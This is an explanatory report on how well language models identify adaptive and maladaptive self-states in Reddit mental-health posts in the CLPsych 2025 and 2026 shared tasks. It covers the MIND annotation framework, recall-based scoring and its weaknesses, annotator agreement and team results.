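# How reliably large language models flag maladaptive psychological states in social media posts, and how the form of the task changes the results

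## What is a maladaptive state, and what is a model asked to find?

Detecting distress in social media posts is a research task in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. A program processes a post and marks the passages where the writer seems, for example, hopeless, harshly self-critical or withdrawn from other people. In recent work the program is usually a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, which learns from very large amounts of text and carries out instructions in ordinary language.

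Several groups could use such marks. Moderators of support forums want to see the most worrying posts first when they cannot read everything. Crisis services want to reach people who write about despair but never call a helpline. Researchers want to follow the moods of thousands of people over years, which would be very expensive to do by interview. A therapist could learn how a patient who has agreed to share posts was doing between appointments.

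For most of the 2010s, researchers tried to classify the person, for example as having depression, post-traumatic stress disorder or a high risk of suicide. So did the best-known competitions in the field, the CLPsych shared tasks, which are held with the Computational Linguistics and Clinical Psychology workshop. Teams build systems, and the organisers score them all on the same data. *Overview of the CLPsych 2025 Shared Task* (Tseriotou, Chim and colleagues, 2025) describes how the aim then changed. In 2022 the organisers gave teams timelines of individual users' posts and asked them to find the moments when mood shifted. In 2024 they asked for the passages that supported a judgement of suicide risk. The 2025 task combined the two, and the Association for Computational Linguistics' call for participants, *CLPsych 2025 Shared task Registration*, described the goal as assessing "dynamic states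 rather than static labels". A label like "depressed" stays the same through good and bad weeks, so it is little help to anyone who wants to know what changed.

### Self-states and the MIND framework

The 2025 and 2026 tasks take their definition of a state from the MIND framework (Multimodal Intrapersonal and Interpersonal Dynamics), a coding scheme by Dana Atzil-Slonim of Bar-Ilan University in Israel. On the university's *MIND Framework* page, her group presents it as a common language for therapists of different schools, meant for tracking what happens moment by moment in therapy. The shared tasks apply it to forum posts, where annotators cannot hear a voice or see a face.

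The unit of the scheme is the self-state, a combination of feeling, behaviour, thought and desire that is active together in a person for a limited time. Everyone has self-states and normally moves between them. *Needs, Modes, and Stances* (Rafaeli and Rafaeli, 2024), which calls them "modes", notes that most people know from experience how different it feels to be hurt, angry, self-critical or playful. The 2025 call for participants describes what happens when people stop moving between states and one rigid state dominates everything else.

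A self-state is adaptive if it helps meet a person's basic needs and maladaptive if it hinders them. The needs in the scheme are relatedness (closeness to other people), autonomy (room to make one's own choices) and competence (being able to do things). This definition is sensible but hard to check. Rafaeli and Rafaeli, who want therapists to put needs at the centre of their work, concede that few studies have directly measured whether people's needs are satisfied. An annotator who sees only a post has to infer whether the writer's needs are being met.

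Each self-state has up to four kinds of elements, known as ABCD: affect, behaviour, cognition and desire. Behaviour and cognition each have two types, one directed at oneself and one at other people. The phrases in this table are invented.

| Element | Adaptive example | Maladaptive example |
|---|---|---|
| Affect (the feeling) | "For once I was proud of myself." | "There's no point hoping any more." |
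| Behaviour toward others | "I rang Dad and we talked it through." | "I check her phone every night." |
| Behaviour toward the self | "I went for a run before work." | "I haven't opened a bill since May." |
| Cognition of others | "My flatmate gets it." | "My friends only put up with me." |
| Cognition of the self | "I did what I could with what I knew." | "I ruin everything I touch." |
| Desire | "I want to learn to drive." | "I'll fail whatever I try." |

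In the last row, the maladaptive side of desire consists of expectations that a need will go unmet. For example, wanting company is adaptive, but being sure that nobody will ever offer it is maladaptive.

Unpleasant feelings can be adaptive. In the affect row, the scheme lists grief, emotional pain and justifiable anger as adaptive, alongside calm and pride. Someone who cries with a friend after a funeral is likely to end up closer to that friend. Someone who is angry at a partner for reading their messages, and says so, is defending their own autonomy. But being angry at everyone and holding them all in contempt drives people away, and the scheme classifies it as maladaptive. *A Baseline for Self-state Identification and Classification in Mental Health Data* (Kim, 2025) reports that the adaptive examples in the expert annotations for the 2025 task include people breaking down in tears or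 getting angry at their partners.

Such cases are a minority, though. *CUNY at CLPsych 2026* (Ziaei Bideh, Job and colleagues, 2026) reports grief or emotional pain as an adaptive feeling in about 5% of the 2026 training posts and justifiable anger in about 1%, compared with 35% for depression, despair or hopelessness. A program that treated all sadness as maladaptive would therefore usually be right, but it would be wrong about the people who are coping with something painful. The most common element is self-criticism, which appears in 57% of posts.

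The scheme is also still changing. Its 2025 list of feelings did not include loneliness or feeling loved, but both appear in the 2026 list, which *Team MKC at CLPsych 2026* (2026) reproduces in a prompt.

### What a maladaptive state is not

A passage can show a maladaptive state without its writer being ill. The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, requires much more for a disorder. Illinois State University's *DSM conceptualization of Mental Disorder* gives its definition, which is a syndrome with a clinically significant disturbance in thinking, emotion regulation or behaviour that reflects some underlying dysfunction. An expectable response to a common loss, such as a death in the family, does not qualify. Clinicians who make a diagnosis consider how long the problem has lasted and how it has affected the person's life, whereas a self-state can pass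 within hours. People with no disorder have maladaptive self-states too, and a person with severe depression may express both adaptive and maladaptive ones in the same post. Tseriotou and colleagues state that nobody should use the output of these systems for diagnosis, especially without a human expert.

Maladaptive states only partly overlap with symptoms, which are signs that count towards a disorder. Hopelessness is both a symptom of depression and a maladaptive feeling in the MIND framework. But the PHQ-9, a standard nine-question form for depression, includes questions about sleep and appetite, and neither is a separate ABCD element. Similarly, "my friends only put up with me" is a textbook maladaptive thought about others, but no PHQ-9 question covers it.

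Suicide risk also differs from a maladaptive state, because it is a forecast of what someone may do. According to the organisers of a 2026 competition on suicide risk at the IEEE BigData conference, clinicians look for specific signs of danger, such as past self-harm or access to dangerous means, and for signs of protection, such as family support. A calm, practical post may contain several danger signs that a post full of self-criticism lacks. Some platforms already run systems that look for suicide risk, and a detector of maladaptive states cannot replace them.

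### The posts and the annotators

The 2025 data come from English-language mental-health forums on Reddit, a website made up of user-run forums, between 2015 and 2021. The organisers reused posts from their 2022 task and commissioned new annotations under the MIND framework. Because full annotation is slow, they cut very long timelines to 10 to 12 representative posts. They also chose timelines with differing amounts of mood change, so that the set would not contain only people in steady decline or only people with stable moods.

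The dataset is small. Teams received 30 timelines with 343 posts to build their systems, and the organisers held back 10 timelines with 94 posts for the test. No user appears in both parts, so a system can't score well by learning one person's writing habits. Annotators marked evidence of self-states in spans, which are continuous stretches of text of any length. The training posts contain 526 maladaptive spans and 399 adaptive ones, an average of fewer than three spans per post.

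Two master's students in clinical psychology marked the posts. A clinical expert trained them, and a senior student who already knew the scheme supervised them. They met during training to reconcile their differences but still disagreed about many spans of text. For each post, they first decided whether it showed an adaptive self-state, a maladaptive one, both or neither. Within each self-state, they then looked for the ABCD elements and, for each one they found, marked the span that showed it most clearly. Finally, they rated the writer's well-being from 1 to 10 and briefly summarized how the states related to each other.

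Annotators mark only one span per element in each post. If a writer criticises themselves four times, the annotators mark one of the four, so unmarked text can still contain evidence.

The spans also often don't match whole sentences. Kim counted 70.2% of the maladaptive spans and 68.7% of the adaptive ones as something other than a whole sentence. The true shares are probably lower, because the test for a whole sentence required a capital letter at the start and punctuation at the end, and many Reddit users leave out both. About a fifth of all spans had fewer than seven words, a figure that doesn't depend on that test.

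### An invented post, marked up

The following post is made up, and so is its writer.

> I started a new job in March. On Sunday I told my sister how hard it has been, and we both cried. Today I skipped the team lunch again because nobody there wants me around. I'm useless at small talk, though I do want to get better at it. Has anyone found a way to get through the first five minutes?

An annotator following the MIND framework might mark it like this:

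| Span | Self-state | Element |
|---|---|---|
| "I told my sister how hard it has been" | Adaptive | Behaviour toward others: relating |
| "we both cried" | Adaptive | Affect: emotional pain |
| "I do want to get better at it" | Adaptive | Desire: competence |
| "I skipped the team lunch again" | Maladaptive | Behaviour toward the self: avoidance |
| "nobody there wants me around" | Maladaptive | Cognition of others: others as detached |
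| "I'm useless at small talk" | Maladaptive | Cognition of the self: self-criticism |

This post has six spans in five sentences, which makes it much denser than a typical post in the data. The first sentence isn't evidence of any particular state, since people start jobs in every state of mind. All six spans are shorter than a sentence, and "we both cried" is only three words. Out of context it reads as distress, but next to the talk with the sister it reads as healthy sadness.

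The fourth sentence contains a span of each type, which is a problem for any system that must give the whole sentence a single label. The third has two maladaptive spans, and the element assigned to the first is debatable. A second annotator could read the skipped lunch as avoiding other people and label it as behaviour toward others, though the span would still count as maladaptive.

The annotator did not mark the final question in the post because they had already used the talk with the sister as the example of relating behaviour. But asking strangers for advice is also a way of relating to others, and Kim found many requests for help among the adaptive spans, so a system could reasonably flag the question.

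### What the model does with such a post

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, it repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word in an enormous collection of text, and after each round a procedure adjusts the parameters so that later predictions are slightly better. Developers then train the model further on examples of instructions and good responses. After that, anyone can steer it with a prompt, the text they give it. For the tasks in this report, the prompt contains instructions, usually a definition or two, and the post. A zero-shot prompt contains no worked examples, a one-shot prompt contains one, and a few-shot prompt contains several.

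Unlike changing the prompt, fine-tuning alters the model's parameters. The developer continues the training on labelled examples of the task, here posts with the spans that experts marked. Fine-tuning usually needs many examples, and 343 posts is a small set. Tseriotou and colleagues suspect that the lack of data held back the smaller models, which depend on fine-tuning.

To protect the people who wrote the posts, the organisers also banned teams from sending any text to an outside company's servers. Teams had to run models on machines they controlled, and 42% of the models in their best 2025 entries had nine billion parameters or fewer. The competition's results therefore come mostly from models of modest size.

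The organisers' zero-shot baseline, a simple system for comparison, used Llama 3.1 8B, a freely downloadable model from Meta with eight billion parameters. Their prompt defined adaptive and maladaptive self-states by their effect on basic needs, and asked the model to extract any sentence from the post that showed either one and to return two lists of passages. It asked for sentences, although the annotators had marked many fragments. For the invented post, a perfect answer would put the three adaptive spans in one list and the three maladaptive spans in the other, and would leave out the new job in March. It would not have to name the elements, and it would not say what, if anything, is wrong with the writer.

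*Overview of the CLPsych 2026 Shared Task* (Ali, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding version of the task, in which systems name the elements and their finer subtypes, such as self-criticism or avoidance, and rate how strongly each self-state is present, from 1 (absent) to 5 (defines the whole post). Systems must also find the points in a timeline where a person's state changes, either in a sudden switch or in a gradual escalation. The invented post might get a 4 for its maladaptive state and a 3 for its adaptive one. A single post cannot show whether the missed lunch marks a change, though the word "again" suggests that it does not.

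## How is a flag judged right or wrong?

For each post in the 2025 task, a system returned two lists of passages, one adaptive and one maladaptive, and a program compared them with the experts' lists. The system's passages seldom begin and end at the same words as the experts' passages. If an expert marked "nobody there wants me around" and a system returned "because nobody there wants me around", a check for identical text would count a miss, even though the system had found the evidence.

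The organisers therefore compared passages by meaning, using BERTScore, a measure that Tianyi Zhang and colleagues published in 2020. A language model converts each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers based on the token and the words around it. Tokens with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each token in the expert's passage, the program finds the most similar token in the system's passage, then averages the similarities. "I wreck everything" scores fairly well against "I ruin everything I touch", though the verbs differ. Extra words in the system's passage do little to lower the score, because the program doesn't check whether they match anything in the expert's passage.

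Raw scores bunch together near the top of the scale, since any two pieces of English have something in common. Tseriotou and colleagues spread them out with a correction that Zhang's group recommends. It uses a baseline, b, which is the average score of sentences paired at random:

rescaled score = (raw score − b) / (1 − b)

Identical passages still score 1, and a random pair scores about 0. Passages less alike than a random pair score below 0. With a baseline of 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.45 becomes −0.1. One team, NoviceTrio, finished with an overall score of −0.03. Submitting nothing would have scored slightly higher, because an empty list scored 0 where the experts had marked something (Chan, Khunkhun and colleagues, 2025, *Prompt Engineering for Capturing Dynamic Mental Health Self-States from Social Media Posts*).

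### Recall and weighted recall

BERTScore compares one passage with one other. To score a whole set of answers, the organisers calculated recall, which is meant to show how much of the experts' evidence a system found. If E is the set of expert spans and H is the set of spans the system returned, then

recall = (1 / |E|) × the sum, over every e in E, of the highest BERTScore(e, h) for any h in H

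The program finds the system span closest to each expert span and averages the scores of these matches, separately for adaptive and maladaptive spans. A team's overall score is usually the mean of the two averages.

Suppose the experts marked two maladaptive passages in one user's timeline, one about being a burden to friends and one about dropping out of a choir. A system marked the first almost word for word, which scores 0.9. It missed the second, but a passage it marked about sleeping through a Saturday is similar enough to score 0.3. Recall is the average, (0.9 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.6.

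The system scored 0.6 here by finding one of the two passages and getting partial credit for an unrelated remark about sleep. Two mediocre matches could also produce 0.6, so the score is not the percentage of evidence found. This kind of recall is useful for ranking systems on the same posts, but much less useful for estimating how many worrying passages a system would miss in a clinic.

The organisers also reported weighted recall, which reduces the score of systems that mark too much. They added up the tokens in all the expert spans in a timeline (n_gold) and in all the system's spans (n_pred), and multiplied recall by a weight:

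w = n_gold / n_pred if n_pred is larger than n_gold, and otherwise w = 1

If the experts' two passages total 40 tokens and the system marks 120, the weight is 40 / 120, or one third, and weighted recall is 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2. A system that marks fewer tokens than the experts gets no length penalty, though its recall will probably be lower.

The weight depends only on the amount of text marked, so it also penalizes systems that find every maladaptive span but return whole sentences. In the invented post about the new job, the three maladaptive spans total 16 words, and the two sentences that contain them total 27. A system that returned exactly those two sentences would miss nothing and flag no irrelevant sentence, but would lose about 40% of its score. The weight also doesn't penalize every false alarm. If the experts marked 40 tokens and a system marks 40 tokens of the wrong text, its weight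 is still 1.

Kim, whose team came third on recall, describes the averaging the other way round, taking the best expert match for each of the system's passages. This can give a very different score. Suppose the system in the example had also marked eight passages that match nothing in the experts' list and so score 0. The organisers' recall would still be 0.6, but Kim's version would average over all ten passages and give 0.12. The slip cannot have affected the official results, which the organisers calculated themselves, but it leaves some doubt about the scores Kim reports for experiments on the training posts.

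Kim describes something close to precision, the share of what a system marked that was right. The organisers had used precision a year earlier. *Overview of the CLPsych 2024 Shared Task* (Chim, Tsakalidis and colleagues, 2024) reported it with recall and F1, which combines the two and is high only when both are high. The 2025 results for self-state evidence include neither precision nor F1.

### Why the organisers favoured recall

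Tseriotou and colleagues give two reasons. They judge that missing important evidence does more harm than supplying too much. They also point out that, under precision, a good piece of evidence would count as an error if the annotators had not picked it as the most salient.

How much harm a false flag does depends on who receives it. A therapist skimming one consenting patient's highlighted posts can ignore a few pointless highlights, but a moderator with thousands of posts in a queue cannot. If flags trigger messages to users, every false flag sends someone an unwarranted message.

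The point about salient spans holds only for posts in which the experts found a self-state. If they found none, there was no less salient passage for a system to find, and a flag on that post is a false alarm by the experts' standard. Such posts are common. *Self-State Evidence Extraction and Well-Being Prediction from Social Media Timelines* (Chakraborty, Jana and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 199 of the 343 training posts had any evidence spans, so 144 (42%) had none.

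False alarms on posts where the experts marked nothing probably don't lower the score under plain recall, because the formula averages over expert spans and those posts have none. The organisers write the formula for a whole user at a time, so it could also mean pooling all of a user's posts. In that case an extra passage could only raise the score, if it happened to resemble an expert span from another day. Neither the organisers nor the two teams that describe the handling of empty lists mention a penalty for marking a post that the experts left blank, though the scoring program could contain one. Weighted recall does count the extra text, but only as part of the timeline's total, so a system can offset ten unnecessary words on a harmless post by marking ten too few on a worrying one.

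Chakraborty and colleagues removed the 144 blank posts before training their model, which was sensible given the scoring. But this left the training data with no posts in which the right answer was to mark nothing, and a tool for ordinary use would encounter such posts very often. Their system had the second-highest overall recall in the competition, 0.602, but its weighted recall was 0.343. The team interprets the drop from overall to weighted recall as a sign of over-extraction.

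### What happens when a system marks nearly everything

Under plain recall, adding a passage to the list can never lower the score, because the program keeps only the best match for each expert span. A team could therefore put every sentence of every post into both lists and expect high recall, even if its system could not tell which sentences showed a maladaptive state.

No team reports doing that, but one came close on maladaptive spans, without a language model. *Capturing the Dynamics of Mental Well-Being* (Sandu, Mihailescu and colleagues, 2025) describes the entries of team BLUE, from the University of Bucharest and the Universitat Politècnica de València. In one entry, the maladaptive detector was a classifier based on word frequencies. It represented each sentence by the words it contained, with more weight on words that were rare in the collection, and a set of decision trees then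 labelled the sentence. The team trained it on the competition's posts and on other material, including statements from a psychological questionnaire about harmful beliefs. Such a classifier ignores word order, so it must give the same label to "I don't hate myself, I hate the job" and "I hate myself, I don't hate the job", which contain exactly the same words.

This classifier, which counts words, reached a maladaptive recall of 0.779. In the organisers' results table, which lists one run per team, no run scored above 0.71, and the competition's overall winner, a language model with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.681. Anyone choosing a system on maladaptive recall alone would therefore have chosen the classifier over the winner and every other run in the table.

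Its weighted recall was 0.192. Dividing that by its maladaptive recall of 0.779 gives an average weight of about a quarter, so the classifier must have marked roughly four times as much text as the experts. When the team kept the same kind of decision trees but replaced the word frequencies with representations from BERT, an early language model, maladaptive recall fell to 0.589 but weighted recall nearly doubled to 0.365, so the two measures rank the systems differently. BLUE's separate detector for adaptive states had a recall of only 0.298, which pulled the word-frequency entry's overall recall down to 0.539 and kept it from winning the competition.

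Kim's simplest method had to label every sentence as either adaptive or maladaptive. On five training timelines, its maladaptive recall was 0.556, or 0.188 weighted. Although it labelled all the text, it missed maladaptive passages in sentences it labelled adaptive, because each sentence could have only one label.

Bringing back the 2024 precision score would not have solved the problem. In that year's task, which asked for evidence of suicide risk, the teams MHNLP and UZH_CLyp both had a recall of 0.910. MHNLP marked more than four times as much text as the experts and UZH_CLyp only about a quarter more, which lowered their weighted recalls to 0.197 and 0.742. Yet their precision was nearly the same, at 0.888 and 0.916. All the text came from a forum about suicide, so even a badly chosen passage resembled something the experts had marked. Chim and colleagues do not mention rescaling their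 scores either, and without rescaling, all scores fall near the top of the scale.

A better remedy is to count labels instead of comparing passages. The 2026 task does this for the elements that systems name in each post, using macro F1. The program calculates an F1 score for each element, then averages the scores so that rare elements count as much as common ones. Both misses and false alarms lower an element's score.

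Over-marking is then easy to see. Ziaei Bideh and colleagues report that one run of the language model Gemma on their validation posts predicted 555 elements where the experts had marked 292, so at most 53% of its predictions could have been right. The best macro F1 in the 2026 competition (0.442) and the best recall in 2025 (0.637) measure different things on different tasks, so the lower score in 2026 doesn't mean that systems got worse. Under the 2026 score, a system can also earn full marks for reporting self-criticism in a post without identifying the words that express it.

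Neither year's score measures what share of flags would be correct (the positive predictive value) on a service whose users differ from those in the dataset.

### How well did the annotators agree?

All of these scores treat the experts' marks as the right answers. To check how reliable those marks are, the 2025 organisers had both annotators mark the same 23 posts. They measured agreement with a relaxed F1, a very lenient test that counts two spans as a match if they share at least one token. The annotators scored 0.58 for maladaptive spans and 0.51 for adaptive ones. So roughly four in ten maladaptive spans and about half of the adaptive ones shared no token with any span the other annotator marked.

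In 2024, agreement on the same measure was 0.96, on 13 posts. The annotators that year already knew each user's level of suicide risk and were looking for text to support it, whereas the 2025 annotators weren't given a risk level. Tseriotou and colleagues attribute the lower agreement in 2025 to the broader task. That seems right, though both samples are too small for a precise comparison.

The organisers then scored the annotators as if they were systems. They treated one annotator's spans as the correct answers and the other's as a submission, swapped the roles, and averaged the two results. The table compares these averages with the scores of three systems on the 94 test posts.

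| Comparison | Recall | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator against the other (23 posts) | 0.469 | 0.387 |
| Chan and colleagues' best system | 0.637 | 0.498 |
| BLUE's word-frequency entry | 0.539 | 0.239 |
| Organisers' zero-shot Llama 3.1 8B, shown five posts at a time | 0.50 | 0.26 |

Seven of the 14 teams clearly beat the agreement between annotators on recall, and so did the organisers' own small zero-shot model, although the organisers describe that agreement as an "upper bound" for systems. Either fairly small language models are better than trained annotators at this task, or annotator agreement does not limit how well a system can score.

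Over-marking accounts for part of the gap. Unlike the annotators, the systems had no limit on how much text they could return. Over-marking may explain the whole gap for the two lower systems in the table, since both drop far below the annotators on weighted recall. The best system stayed ahead of the annotators by 0.11 overall after weighting, although Chan and colleagues report that its maladaptive score fell from 0.681 to 0.455, so it marked perhaps 1.5 times as much text as the experts. Weighting also reduces the annotators' score, because whenever one of them marked more than the other, the comparison in that direction lost points.

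The samples differ as well. At the training set's average of 2.7 spans per post, 23 posts would contain about 60 spans. The organisers do not explain how they chose those posts or whether any of them are in the test set. If the posts were unusually ambiguous, agreement would be low for reasons unrelated to the systems. Scoring the systems on the same 23 posts would resolve this uncertainty, but the published results do not include those scores.

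Short spans are another likely cause, and their effect could remain after weighting. In the invented sentence "Today I skipped the team lunch again because nobody there wants me around", one annotator might mark only "I skipped the team lunch again" and another only "nobody there wants me around". Both have found real evidence, but their spans share no words, and BERTScore might give the pair 0.2. A system that returns the whole sentence might score 0.8 against either annotator. The sentence has 13 words and the spans have six and five, so weighting reduces the system's score to 0.37 or 0.31, which is still above 0.2. The system scores higher because the whole sentence includes both spans, not because it identifies what is wrong better than either annotator.

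Agreement between two people is also not a ceiling for a more general reason, which the well-being ratings from the same task illustrate. The annotators' ratings from 1 to 10 differed by a mean squared error of 2.913 (the average of the squared differences). Suppose that each rating is a true value plus a random error, and that the two annotators' errors are independent and equally large. The difference between two annotators then contains two errors. A system that knew the true value would differ from each annotator by only one error, so its mean squared error would be half as large, about 1.46. The best official entry scored 1.92, and Chan and colleagues reached 1.67 in later experiments. Both results beat the agreement between annotators but fall short of what a perfect rater could achieve. The calculation assumes that the 23 posts are typical, so the exact figure shouldn't be relied on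 heavily, but a system clearly doesn't need superhuman judgement to beat 2.913.

The best system's result still has value, because it predicted the annotators' choices better than most rivals did, and without marking most of the post. But the annotators were students who worked from text alone, and the comparison did not include experienced clinicians who can ask the person questions. Because the annotators' marks are the answer key, a system that marked an important passage they had overlooked would gain nothing and could lose points on weighted recall. To find out whether a model reads these posts better than a clinician, researchers would have to give both the same posts and have other clinicians judge the marked passages without knowing which had chosen them.

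## How accurate are language models at this?

Fourteen teams entered the 2025 evidence task, which measured recall on a scale where identical passages score 1 and passages paired at random score about 0. Ten teams scored from 0.43 to 0.64, and the other four from −0.03 to 0.28. The table shows some of the results that Tseriotou and colleagues published, with weighted recall in brackets.

| System | Method | Overall | Adaptive | Maladaptive |
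|---|---|---|---|---|
| uOttawa (Chan and colleagues) | Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 0.64 (0.50) | 0.59 (0.54) | 0.68 (0.46) |
| MMKA (Chakraborty and colleagues) | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.60 (0.34) | 0.52 (0.37) | 0.68 (0.31) |
| Zissou (Kim) | Gemma 2 9B, prompted | 0.58 (0.32) | 0.45 (0.31) | 0.71 (0.34) |
| EAIonFlux | Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 0.52 (0.47) | 0.52 (0.48) | 0.52 (0.46) |
| Organisers' baseline | BART, fine-tuned | 0.40 (0.38) | 0.47 (0.46) | 0.34 (0.30) |
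| Organisers' baseline | Llama 3.1 8B, zero-shot | 0.36 (0.34) | 0.31 (0.29) | 0.41 (0.38) |

The two maladaptive figures in the last row are swapped from the order the organisers printed, because only the swapped order matches their overall averages. Both baselines in the table process one post at a time. The organisers' zero-shot model had higher recall when given five posts at once, and only seven teams beat that version.

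The winning team prompted a 70-billion-parameter model and led on both measures. Chakraborty and colleagues came second with RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that they fine-tuned to label every token as adaptive, maladaptive or neither. They then gave each sentence its most frequent label. RoBERTa's largest standard version has about 355 million parameters, roughly a two-hundredth as many as the winning model. A model of that size runs on an ordinary computer, so a clinic could use it while keeping patients' text on its own machines.

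The second-place system's rank somewhat overstates its accuracy, because it marked too much text as maladaptive, about 2.2 times as much as the experts did. On weighted recall, it falls to eighth, and Kim's system falls from third to ninth.

The type of method alone predicts little about a system's accuracy. Team CIOL's system and BLUE's classifier both used decision trees and word frequencies, but recall for maladaptive states was 0.26 for CIOL and 0.779 for BLUE. The two systems differed greatly in how much text they marked.

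The test set has only ten users, so the 0.02 gap between second and third place could easily disappear with ten different users. The gap between the winner and the single-post zero-shot baseline is too large to dismiss as an effect of which users were chosen.

The best entry predicted the well-being ratings with a mean squared error of 1.92, or a typical error of about 1.4 points. Giving every post a 7, the most common rating in the training data, produced a mean squared error of 7.30, and two teams did worse. Sorting posts into three bands (serious, moderate or minimal impairment) was harder. The best macro F1 was 0.39, and the two annotators scored only 0.403 against each other. A rating that is off by one point often falls in the wrong band, so the bands are a poor basis for deciding who needs help.

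### Signs of coping

Thirteen of the 14 teams had higher recall for maladaptive evidence than for adaptive evidence, and the other, EAIonFlux, scored the same on both. The best maladaptive recall was 0.71, and the best adaptive recall was 0.59. Some teams had far wider gaps, such as ResBin, which scored 0.68 on maladaptive evidence and 0.26 on adaptive evidence.

Tseriotou and colleagues suggest that positive experiences are subtler than negative ones, and they cite psychological research in which bad events attracted more attention than good ones. They also note that model size seemed to matter. Prompted models with seven to nine billion parameters were among the best at finding maladaptive evidence. The teams that did best on adaptive evidence either used 70-billion-parameter models with carefully chosen examples or fine-tuned much smaller models.

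That explanation is plausible, but the weighted scores suggest another. Averaged over the 14 teams, recall is 0.13 higher for maladaptive evidence than for adaptive evidence, but only 0.02 higher after weighting for length. The winning system's weighted recall is higher for adaptive evidence (0.54) than for maladaptive (0.46). Systems marked text as maladaptive more liberally, which raises unweighted recall, so much of their apparent skill at spotting distress may come from applying that label more often.

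Results from the organisers' BART baseline also suggest that adaptive evidence is not harder for every kind of system. BART is another small language model, which the organisers fine-tuned separately for each type of evidence. It scored 0.47 on adaptive spans and 0.34 on maladaptive ones, and would have tied for fourth place among the teams on weighted adaptive recall. Part of the difficulty may come from asking a small, general-purpose model to recognise coping from a short definition.

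None of this recovers the adaptive evidence that systems missed, and missing it can badly distort the picture. Suppose someone writes in March, "I'm a burden to everyone," and in May, "I'm still a burden to everyone, but I rang my sister back and we walked her dog." A system that finds only the maladaptive passages will return the same thought both times and show no change. A therapist would want to know about the phone call and the walk, because they show what has started to help.

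The same problem appears in written summaries. The organisers compared the teams' summaries of single posts with the experts' summaries. Quality rose with the number of maladaptive spans in a post but stayed about the same regardless of the number of adaptive spans. A clinician who read only the summaries would miss some of the same information.

### Finer categories and too many labels

The 2026 task, which Ali and colleagues organised, had 32 categories, 16 adaptive and 16 maladaptive. A system had to choose one category, or answer that none was present, for each of the six elements on each side, which made 12 decisions per post.

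*DreamerNLplus* (Zhyrko, Lal and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the full rankings. The City University of New York (CUNY) team came first among 17 teams with a macro F1 of 0.442, and StateOfMIND came second with 0.441. The middle team scored 0.318. The organisers' baseline, Llama 3.1 8B with one worked example, scored 0.247, and four teams scored lower. On the five-point rating of how strongly each self-state was present, even the best entry was typically off by about 0.9 points.

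Rare categories explain part of the low scores. *Team MKC at CLPsych 2026* notes that some categories had only one training example and others had none. Its fine-tuned four-billion-parameter model scored 0.361 and came sixth. Without a correction, a model can do reasonably well in training while ignoring rare categories. During development, the team gave mistakes on those categories more weight in training, which raised the model's score on held-out posts from 0.232 to 0.333.

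Other teams tried to fill the gaps with artificial examples. Buyanov, Valieva and Mazurina (2026), in *psytechlab at CLPsych 2026*, had a language model write 500 texts for each category and added translated examples from a Russian dataset. The resulting sentence classifier had a macro F1 of 0.80 on test data from the same largely machine-written mixture, but scored 0.274 on real posts in the competition. The team attributes much of the classifier's difficulty to irrelevant sentences, which greatly outnumber relevant ones in real posts. The classifier confused them with 23 of the 32 categories, most often with relating behaviour.

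The winning team had the same problem with prompted models. In the run described earlier, Gemma marked 555 elements and the experts marked 292, on ten users' timelines that Ziaei Bideh and colleagues had held back to compare their methods. Even if Gemma had found every element the experts marked, only 53% of its labels would have been correct, so the true share was almost certainly lower. Pooled F1 is twice the number of correct labels divided by the total number that the system and the experts marked, which is 847 here. A pooled F1 of 0.5 would mean about 212 correct labels, or 38% of the 555. The team doesn't publish a pooled score for this run, but Gemma's average macro F1 scores on the same posts were between 0.32 and 0.37.

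The prompt also listed how often each category appeared in the training posts (0.6% for mania, for example), but this did not prevent over-prediction.

The team combined several runs by majority vote, keeping a label only if most of them agreed on it. A single Gemma setup scored 0.416 on the test. Combining five predictions from two models raised the score to 0.431, and combining seven from three models raised it to 0.442, less than 0.03 above the single setup.

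Scores differed more between two sets of users. The Gemma setup that scored 0.416 on the test had averaged 0.354 on the held-back timelines. That difference of 0.06 is about as large as the gap between first and fifth place in the competition, so the exact order near the top deserves little weight.

Llama 3.1 8B also over-predicted changes in mood across a timeline. When Zhyrko and colleagues prompted it with five examples, it found 76% of the sudden switches and 92% of the gradual escalations, but only 30% of the switches and 39% of the escalations it flagged were real. A conventional classifier that they trained on the 30 available timelines under-predicted switches instead. It found only 24% of them, though 46% of those it flagged were real.

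Specialised training did better on this task than it had on the 32 categories. The organisers' fine-tuned version of TempoFormer, a model designed for sequences of posts, scored a macro F1 of 0.572. Only three of the 18 teams beat it, and the best reached 0.60.

### Depression, distorted thinking and suicide risk

Models do better on broader categories. Gulino and Petrucci (2026), in *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models*, tested nine models on about 6,000 labelled Reddit posts. Each model decided which of eight emotions a post expressed, including hopelessness, loneliness, worthlessness and suicidal intent. The researchers used zero-shot prompts and ran the models on their own hardware.

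The best prompted model, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, had a macro F1 of 0.70. BART, a small model fine-tuned on thousands of posts, reached 0.76. This might be expected, since RoBERTa did well with only a few hundred training posts.

The two researchers published precision and recall for every model. Recall divided by precision gives the number of labels a model assigned for each label in the answer key. A value above 1 means the model assigned too many.

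| Model | Precision | Recall | Labels assigned per true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.58 | 0.87 | 1.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.84 | 1.27 |
| Samantha-Mistral 7B | 0.56 | 0.90 | 1.61 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.64 | 0.84 | 1.31 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.73 | 0.77 | 1.05 |
| BART, fine-tuned | 0.74 | 0.86 | 1.16 |

All nine prompted models except the smallest assigned too many labels. Samantha-Mistral, a version of Mistral adapted for psychological conversation, found slightly more of the maladaptive states than ordinary Mistral, but its precision was 0.56, compared with 0.66. The adaptation therefore mostly made the model more likely to flag distress.

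The scores are not directly comparable with those from 2026. Choosing among eight emotions is easier than choosing among 32 categories, several of which differ only in whether a thought concerns closeness or autonomy. The depression labels also leave out coping, so a model could do well on them and still be unable to tell healthy grief from despair.

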